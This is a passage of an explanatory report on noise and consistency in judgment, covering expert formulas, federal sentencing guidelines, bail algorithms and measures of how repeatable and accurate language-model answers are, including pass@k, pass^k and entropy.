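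Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying one psychologist, presumably because it cancelled their individual quirks as well as their day-to-day inconsistency. But the biggest improvement came from using the right weights. Replacing a psychologist with a copy added 0.03, and replacing the copy with the best weighted sum added another 0.15. A copy can't provide that second improvement because it includes the expert's mistaken beliefs. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a formula built from their decisions will reproduce it.

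Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, went further and used random weights instead of the expert's. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced only that last step. In one simulation they drew seven random weights and applied them to every candidate. In another they drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' ratings of the candidates' job performance.

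| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Adding up the seven ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

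Random weights applied to everyone did better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs for Company A and in all the runs for Company B. Yu and Kuncel conclude that applying the weights consistently matters more than the weights themselves.

I think that this conclusion is too strong.

All seven qualities were desirable in a manager, and Yu and Kuncel allowed only positive weights, so their random formulas always counted each quality in the right direction. Reversing the signs would turn the 0.34 into −0.34 and leave the formula just as consistent. The formulas also relied heavily on human judgment, because the psychologists had supplied the seven ratings. More than twenty psychologists at each company had rated different candidates, so part of the gain may have come from removing differences between psychologists rather than from correcting any one person's inconsistency.

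Experts can also know things that a formula leaves out. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, and anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. Yu and Kuncel accept this, but argue that such cases are rare and that experts too often think they have found one.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

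Congress tried something similar with judges in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which set up a commission to write guidelines. The guidelines took effect in November 1987 and gave a sentencing range in months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) reviews two early evaluations of the sentencing guidelines. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the identity of the judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% in 1994–95.

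In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Booker that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory. Two rulings in 2007, Gall and Kimbrough, gave judges more freedom still. Yang linked hundreds of thousands of defendants to their judges to measure how sentencing changed. Many courthouses assign cases at random, so their judges get similar cases on average, and lasting differences between their average sentences must come from the judges. Before Booker, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than an average judge did. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months.

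Binding rules therefore seem to have made judges' sentences more alike, and loosening the rules seems to have reversed that. But these studies mostly measure level noise (differences in judges' average severity) and can miss pattern noise (differences in how judges respond to particular cases), because two judges almost never sentence the same real defendant.

Some of the discretion may also have moved to prosecutors, who choose the charges that a judge bound by rules has to start from. A study quoted by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission found that mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress sets separately from the guidelines, transferred discretion from judges to prosecutors. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) warns that research on sentencing alone misses disparities that arise earlier, in charging and plea bargaining. Even if judges gave identical sentences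 for identical charges, two people who did the same thing might be sentenced differently because prosecutors charged them differently.

It is much harder to say whether the sentences became more accurate, since there is no correct sentence to compare them with. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal district judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the binding one. This is weak evidence because judges have an obvious interest in their own discretion, but if the binding guidelines had plainly produced better sentences, one would expect more judges to prefer them.

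### One rule for crack and another for powder

The cocaine guidelines show what can go wrong with consistent sentencing. Under the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, selling 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine. The Sentencing Commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into its guidelines, so it also affected sentences well above the minimum. Supporters considered crack more addictive and more closely tied to violence. Critics replied that the two are forms of the same drug and that the harsher rule fell mostly on Black defendants. By 1995 the Commission wanted to abandon the ratio, but Congress refused.

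Derrick Kimbrough, the defendant in the 2007 case, faced a guideline range of 19 to 22½ years. If all his cocaine had been powder, the range would have been roughly 8 to 9 years. The trial judge thought the crack guideline unreasonable and sentenced him to 15 years. The Supreme Court upheld the judge's right to disagree with the guideline. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010.

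Suppose the critics were right, and the correct sentence for someone like Kimbrough was 9 years. If every judge follows the rule and gives 19, there is no noise, and the mean squared error is 10², or 100. If half the judges instead give 9, the average sentence is 14, so the bias is 5 and the noise is also 5. The mean squared error is then 25 + 25, or 50, half what it was, even though the judges have become much less consistent. If the supporters were right and the correct sentence was 19 years, the same change would raise the error from 0 to 50.

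Medicine has had a similar problem, but there a trial could settle who was right. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to keep them off peanuts until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues then assigned 640 high-risk infants either to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them (*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, 2015). By age five, about 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3% of those who ate them. Official American guidance now recommends introducing peanut early. The more uniformly paediatricians followed the old advice, the more children they put at risk, and the fewer children there were who ate peanuts early and whose health might have revealed the mistake.

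### Bail decisions, where the outcome is known

Bail is a better test than sentencing because it involves a prediction that can turn out wrong. In New York, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's record and current charges. They estimated that using it could cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more missed appearances.

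Such estimates are difficult because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They used the algorithm to select which of these defendants to jail to match the release rate of stricter judges, then compared the results with those judges' actual results.

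Part of the algorithm's advantage came from consistency. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to predict the judges' decisions, as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and it also outperformed the judges. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual practice, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse overall.

A model of the judges still repeats any mistake they make regularly, while an algorithm trained on outcomes can correct those mistakes too. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) analysed the same New York data with a method for detecting such mistakes, developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether a judge's decisions could have come from accurate predictions of risk, allowing for some information that only the judge had. If they could not, the judge is making systematic errors. Rambachan himself estimated that at least 20% of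 the city's judges make such errors, which greater consistency would not remove.

An algorithm can also be consistent without being accurate. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for more than a million people. According to *Psychological AI*, its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

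### The critics of noise reduction and Kahneman's reply

Some critics accept that the guidelines reduced disagreement but still object to them. The law professor Kate Stith, who co-wrote one of the studies that found a smaller gap between judges, and the federal judge José Cabranes argued that the guidelines reflect a fear of human judgment. They wrote that "no mechanical solution can satisfy the demands of justice" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *Noise*). The crack guideline partly supports their argument, because judges could see what was unusual about a case but could not act on it. Their argument is weaker when two judges see the same facts and give different sentences only because one dislikes burglars more.

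*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's definition of noise as unwanted variation because it never requires them to say what makes variation unwanted. The review asks why lenient judges, rather than average ones, should be considered noisy. A noise audit counts harsh judges too, but the review is right that a sentence isn't correct just because it is average. When most judges are too harsh, a lenient judge who sentences correctly adds to the measured noise.

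Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), psychologists who study how people weigh evidence, describe a technique for finding the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgments, essentially the one Goldberg used. On this view, two experts who weigh the same facts differently may each have a policy worth discussing, and their disagreement is not just error. Kahneman (2022) replied by email that what his book calls pattern noise is part of what they call policy, and that professionals should draw the distinction. He defended the book's definition by saying that it concerns people who speak for an organisation and "are expected to speak in a single voice".

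That reply works well for underwriters at one company but less well for judges, because Stith and Cabranes dispute how far judges should decide alike.

Other critics doubt the book's remedies more than its claim that human judgment is inconsistent. Econlib's reviewer notes that the book recommends both choosing open-minded people and binding them with tighter rules, and suspects that the rules would drive such people away. He also points out that in manufacturing, preventing defects early works better than inspecting for them at the end, and suggests that for criminal justice this would mean working on more reliable enforcement before sentencing. *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, agrees that capricious judgment is an important subject but says the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of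 often weak research. Neither objection gives much reason to doubt the audits, which measure disagreement directly.

In an interview excerpted in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman also says that noise is very useful where there is a selection process, as in evolution. Differences between judges could be useful in this way if someone compared the results of different sentences and rewrote the guidelines to match. Many people expected lawmakers to redesign the system after Booker, but according to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, Congress never did, and the Commission never really changed its guidelines to reflect the ruling.

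## Where variation in a language model's answers comes from and how it is measured

Some of the variation in a language model's answers comes from the random draw that picks each token, and some comes from rounding errors in the computer. Answers can also change because a user words the question differently or because the provider updates the model. These causes need different remedies, and a test that detects one of them can easily miss the others.

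### Random draws

Before each draw, the software turns the model's raw score for every possible next token into a probability. If y is a token's score and T is the temperature, then

probability of a token = e^(y/T) / (sum of e^(y/T) over all possible tokens)

Lowering the temperature increases a more probable token's lead over a less probable one. At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is their ratio at a temperature of 1 raised to the power 1/T. If "approve" leads "deny" by 7 to 3 at a temperature of 1, it leads by about 4,800 to 1 at 0.1. The formula is undefined at 0, so the software skips the random draw at that setting.

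Without random draws, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. On some tasks, a model's accuracy still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. On college mathematics, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on only half the questions.

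These models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Atil and colleagues could not inspect the companies' servers, but they suspected that the variation came from shortcuts providers use to run models faster. When they ran the smallest Llama model on their own machines without such shortcuts, its output was the same every time.

### How other people's requests change the rounding

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post by Horace He, traces the nondeterminism to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

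A language model does a huge number of such additions for every token. To save time, the provider's server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For small batches, the software may split a long sum among several processors to keep them all busy. For large batches, it may do the whole sum on one processor. The same numbers are then added in a different order, which changes the rounding.

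The effect on the probabilities is usually tiny. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and all the later text then follows from a different token. A user can therefore get a different answer to the same prompt because other people are using the service, even though nothing in their requests leaks into the user's own.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. This shows that the main cause can't be the chip's processors working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. The server as a whole is also deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests would produce the same outputs, but no single user knows or controls that set.

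To measure this effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave the physicist's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are true, so this difference was harmless, but a near-tie between "approve" and "deny" could lead to opposite decisions on the same case.

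The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When the lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers to do this, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had not yet tried hard to speed it up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the use of the same approach in SGLang, another program for running language models.

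Code that gives reproducible answers on one machine may give different answers on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change a model's responses. The effect is larger in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of argument. Perfect determinism may not be desirable, since it repeats mistakes too. It also guarantees the same answer only for identical inputs, so even an added comma could change the answer.

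### Wording, option order and earlier answers

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on altered versions of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Changing only the surface form of the questions lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. If the new wording only added noise, some changes should help about as much as others hurt. The paper attributes the drop to the models having partly memorised the exam, whose questions were in their training data. On this reading, accuracy fell mainly because some of the models' right answers had depended on recognising the original wording, and less because the new wording made the models erratic.

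The order of the options can also change a model's answers. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) gave personality questionnaires to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, and found that equivalent prompts and reordered options produced different scores. These questionnaires have no correct answers, so the researchers could not tell which version gave a model's real score. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, also finds that small changes in prompts shift models' outputs, but it reports that some advanced models show stable personality scores across settings.

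An effect of wording can be repeatable. At a temperature of 0, a model might approve a refund every time a customer "requests" one and refuse every time a customer "wants" one. A customer who always uses the same word would see a bias, while the company, whose customers use both words, would see noise, because customers with the same claim would get different outcomes. Neither lowering the temperature nor fixing the rounding would remove this noise.

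In a long conversation, a model's own earlier answers become part of its input. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested 26 models on decisions facing Korean students, such as how to divide resources or handle an ethical conflict. Models sometimes reversed a decision when the model's previous answer was put back into the prompt. Lee and Park then made the models keep a running record that separated facts from assumptions and emotional signals. Among the newer models, this cut the rate of reversals from 0.385 to 0.069. They do not claim that the decisions got better, because they measured only whether the models stuck to them.

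### Variation that comes from the marking

Hua and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Many tests use a simple program that looks for an exact letter or phrase. Suppose the right option is "B: late payment" and the program looks for the letter B. The model might reply "B" to one version of the prompt and reply to another that the customer paid late. It has made the same choice both times, but the program marks the second reply wrong. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the meaning of the replies instead, the differences between prompts shrank substantially.

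Atil and colleagues' results show how large such an artefact can be. In one task, the model had to pick a humorous edit of a band's or film's name. GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times on 95% of the questions, but wrote exactly the same text all ten times on none of them. Only the choice matters to a person reading the answer, but the text can matter when another program has to read it, since an unexpected format might stop that program from working.

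Judging answers by meaning can also be unreliable, because a language model that marks answers can be inconsistent, as Yagubyan's judge models were. Hua and colleagues give good reason to distrust a sensitivity score based on exact matching, but their argument does not rule out real sensitivity. For example, a model that approves a loan under one wording of the prompt and denies it under another has changed its decision, regardless of how the answers are marked.

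### Models that change over time

A provider can also replace or adjust the model behind a service. A company that tested the service in March may be relying on results for a model the service no longer uses. Testers can look for such changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing how often each answer appears. One changed answer is weak evidence, because random sampling could have caused it. But if a service approves an application in 80 of 100 runs one week and in 50 of 100 the next, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

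For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then checked the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways. This avoids the problem of exact matching, because a person decides whether a difference in wording matters.

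Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and clear failures of consistency were rare. In one such failure, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact found other recurring weaknesses, such as presenting outdated information as current or describing rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could make either mistake every day for ten weeks and still be consistent.

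Daily tests like these show the changes users see, but not what caused them. A different answer on Monday might come from random sampling, a busier server or an updated model. The change might also be an improvement. If the government changes a benefit rate on Sunday night, a chatbot that still gives the old rate on Monday is wrong.

### Agreement rates and entropy

Researchers can measure variation in several ways by asking a model the same question many times. The strictest measure is the total agreement rate used by Atil and colleagues, which is the share of questions on which every run gives the same answer. More runs create more chances for an answer to differ, so a rate from ten runs is not comparable with a rate from fifty.

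Researchers can also measure the share of runs that give the most common answer, or compare every pair of runs and count how many pairs agree, as in a noise audit. Neither measure falls to zero just because one run gives a different answer.

Entropy takes account of how the less common answers are spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs that give each different answer, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

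Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it splits evenly between two answers, and 2 if it splits evenly among four. The table compares these measures for a model that handles the same application ten times.

| Decisions in ten runs | Share of most common decision | Pairs of runs that agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 approve | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 8 approve, 2 deny | 80% | 64% | 0.72 |
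| 8 approve, 1 denies, 1 refers to a manager | 80% | 62% | 0.92 |
| 5 approve, 5 deny | 50% | 44% | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same most common decision, with the same share of runs, but the entropy is higher in the third because the other two runs disagree with each other. None of these measures depends on how far apart the answers are. If the answers are numbers, such as premiums, an average difference or a standard deviation is more informative, since quotes of $500 and $501 are different answers but nearly the same decision.

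To measure agreement across rewordings, researchers ask the question in several ways and compare the answers. They also need to run each wording several times to separate the effect of the wording from that of random sampling. If a model approves an application ten times out of ten under one wording and denies it ten times out of ten under another, its agreement is 100% within each wording and zero between them. Someone who ran each wording only once would see one approval and one denial, and might attribute the difference to chance.

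A researcher can calculate all of these measures without knowing the right answers, but they don't show whether the model's answers are correct. In Atil and colleagues' college mathematics test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had much higher total agreement than GPT-4o, giving the same answer all ten times on 89% of the questions, compared with 50%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was right all ten times on only 34% of the questions, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer ten times on another 55%. GPT-4o was right all ten times on 44%.

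### Pass@k and pass^k

For many tasks, what people want to know is whether the model will be right every time. Two measures with confusingly similar names deal with repeated success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

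If a model succeeds 97% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and for sixteen attempts it is only 61%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant when a system handles applications and nobody is there to discard its bad attempts.

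The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on every question. Suppose instead that it always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong. Its average success rate is still 97%, but its pass^4 is also 97%, because repeating a question never changes the result. At that average, pass^4 can range from about 88.5% to 97%. A value close to 88.5% means that failures occur more or less at random, while one close to 97% means that the same questions fail each time.

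Pass^k measures correctness as well as consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a pass^k of zero, though its agreement rate is perfect and Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score would be 1. A rise in pass^k could mean that the model has become more consistent or that it has learned to do something it used to get wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reliably get easy questions right, whereas most well-known AI benchmarks use hard problems to find the limit of what a model can do. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting objects and simple arithmetic. One prompt shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts are grouped into 136 families,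 each with an original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects but keep the same logic.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100% on the prompt families. When they had to succeed every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest model tested scored 18.6%.

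The 88.5% calculated above is for four attempts, but Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a family counts only if all sixteen answers are right, four for each of its four prompts. This fits Kelly and colleagues' own description, which requires success both on repeated attempts and on all the variations. Comparing 85.8% with 88.5% therefore doesn't show that the top models' mistakes are close to random.

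The right comparison is therefore with sixteen independent attempts. If errors were random, a model that got 97% of attempts right would get through only 61% of the families without a mistake, far fewer than the top five did. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right. It would have passed about 70% of the families if its errors were random, and 97.8% if it had failed every attempt in some families and none in the others. It passed 92.4%. So its mistakes are concentrated in a minority of families, where it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

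Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image, and that errors of visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. These are mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. This suggests that some apparent unreliability comes from a limited ability to perceive images, which affects answers about some pictures and not others.

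The family score also depends on more than decision consistency. The variations are different questions, often with different answers, so a model that always got three right and the fourth wrong would be perfectly repeatable but receive no credit. Kelly and colleagues also report the difference between the scores for succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. This difference measures erratic performance somewhat more closely, because a family that a model can never solve adds nothing to it.

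The exam presumably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for easy questions that models get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found such a failure absurd. People also make mistakes on these prompts. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily get all sixteen right.

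### Steady advice from an unsteady answer

A model can pass every test that repeats the same prompt and still give one client very different advice on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) showed how, through an audit of financial advice. Human and automated advisers commonly ask clients how much risk they are willing to take and use the answer to decide how much of their money to put in shares. But people don't answer this question reliably. In an American survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer from the four options the second time.

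Bakshi and colleagues took 800 of these households and asked seven language models what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They described each household twice, once with its 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer, and kept everything else, including age, income and wealth, the same. For 200 of the households, they also sent each prompt twice, unchanged. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

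| Model | Same prompt twice | 2007 answer against 2009 answer | Only households that changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

Repeating a prompt changed the advice by 0.6 to 4.2 points, while switching between a household's two answers changed it by 10 to 16. The second range is averaged over all 800 households, most of which gave the same answer both times. Gemini's advice changed the least of any model's when the prompt was repeated, but the most when a household changed its answer. Testing it only by repetition would have missed nearly all the variation its clients could experience.

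The random draw can't explain the change in advice, because the change was about the same size when Bakshi and colleagues repeated part of the test at a temperature of 0. They also tried three other versions of the prompt, which altered the result by at most 2.5 points. Each model replied with a percentage, so a marking program was unlikely to misread the answer.

Some of the households may really have changed their minds, particularly since the 2008 financial crisis came between the two interviews. To check this, Bakshi and colleagues also used answers from 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still changed by 11 to 18 points.

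An adviser should respond to what clients say about risk, so the right amount of movement isn't zero. Bakshi and colleagues estimated it with the same idea of reliability that limits a doctor's accuracy. The correlation between the households' two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in the answers. The weight that an adviser should then give to the part of an answer that those facts don't predict is

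(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

A change in a client's answer should move the advice about a third as much as it would if clients answered perfectly reliably. Discounting the answers this way would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The estimate assumes that when the prompt describes the client's answer as very reliable, the model's advice reflects its view of how attitudes to risk should affect advice. The estimate doesn't establish what the right advice is.

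When warned that a client's answer was unreliable, some models gave steadier advice, but they did so by relying more on the client's age and moving cautious clients towards an average portfolio. For clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client had given a mistaken answer and then corrected it, one question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed that the change was real.

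## Whether consistent answers from language models are more often right

People who ask a chatbot the same question three times and get the same answer each time will probably trust it more than if they had asked once. Agreement is a good sign if the model's right answers recur and its wrong ones vary. But if the model repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones, agreement doesn't help the user tell whether the answer is right. Researchers have found both patterns.

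### Agents that take the same steps each time

Some of the best evidence that consistent answers are more often right comes from agents that search for information. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from different passages. Each model ran as an agent that could search for documents, open one or submit an answer. It attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs across the four models. Mehta then counted the distinct sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

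| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |

An agent was right 82% to 87% of the time when it took at most two routes, but only 41% to 65% of the time when it took four or more.

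Most of that gap comes from the erratic questions. Claude's accuracy was 5 points above its average on the steady questions but 21 points below it on the erratic ones. GPT-5 and Gemini show the same imbalance, though Llama doesn't. For Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, then, erratic answers should lower our confidence more than steady answers should raise it.

Mehta also compared the final answers, which can agree even when the steps differ. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, which were then right 87% to 88% of the time. But they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, and many of the answers they withheld were correct. Claude's most common answer would have been right on about 73% of the questions it skipped. Gemini gained almost nothing, since 73.4% of its unanimous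 answers were right, compared with 72.2% of its single answers.

### How much of the link is task difficulty

Differences in question difficulty could produce this pattern by affecting both consistency and accuracy, even if consistency itself did not improve accuracy. On an easy question, the first search finds the right document, so the agent takes the same short route every time and answers correctly. On a hard one, the first search fails, the agent's next steps vary from run to run, and it is more likely to be wrong.

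To allow for this, Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the four models' average accuracy on it, then compared steady and erratic questions of similar difficulty. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on the steady ones.

| Difficulty | Questions | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 132 | −0.5 | +6.8 | +11.2 | +16.5 |
| Medium | 32 | +6.4 | +15.0 | +6.7 | +34.3 |
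| Hard | 36 | −5.8 | +8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| All questions | 200 | +26.1 | +32.8 | +17.6 | +45.3 |

Holding difficulty constant removes most of the original gap. The number of sequences then explains about 24% of the remaining variation in accuracy for Gemini, under 3% for GPT-5 and Llama, and essentially none for Claude. Claude was both steady and right on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to explain.

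The negative figures for hard questions are partly due to marking errors. The marking program rejected "Kelly Osbourne", for example, because the official answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient marking, all four models did 9 to 16 points better on the hard questions where they behaved steadily than on those where they behaved erratically. But even when they were steady, they were wrong on hard questions more often than right. The program marked 52 of the 61 steady cases across the four models wrong, and about 30% of those 52 were actually right, which leaves roughly 36 wrong.

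The adjustment for difficulty is rough. A model's own failures help classify a question as hard, which could hide some of the real link between consistency and accuracy. But questions within one band still differ in difficulty, which could exaggerate the link. Some groups are also tiny; Llama, for example, answered consistently on only six of the medium questions.

A cleaner test is to change how consistent a model is and see whether its accuracy changes too. Mehta did this on 20 of the questions by changing the temperature. At 0, Claude and Gemini each took a single route in all five runs. At 0.7, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 routes. Claude's accuracy was 85% at both settings, and Gemini's was 75% at both. Twenty questions is a small sample, and in a separate test an older model, GPT-4o, gained 9 points at a temperature of 0. Still, the results suggest that models are consistent mostly when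 a question is easy, and that forcing a model to be consistent usually won't make it more accurate.

### Ten repetitions of exam questions

Multiple-choice exams avoid some of these problems because it is obvious whether two answers match. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine of the ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of the general exam MMLU with four options per question, and MedQA, a medical exam with five.

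At the lowest temperature, 0.3, most of the small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) answered between 50% and 80% of the questions consistently. The table shows three models that behaved very differently.

| Model and exam | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy of consistent answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, general | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 43% |
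| Mixtral 8x7B, general | 0.3 | 99% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, general | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B, medical | 0.3 | 79% | 29% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, medical | 1.0 | 43% | 19% | 30% |

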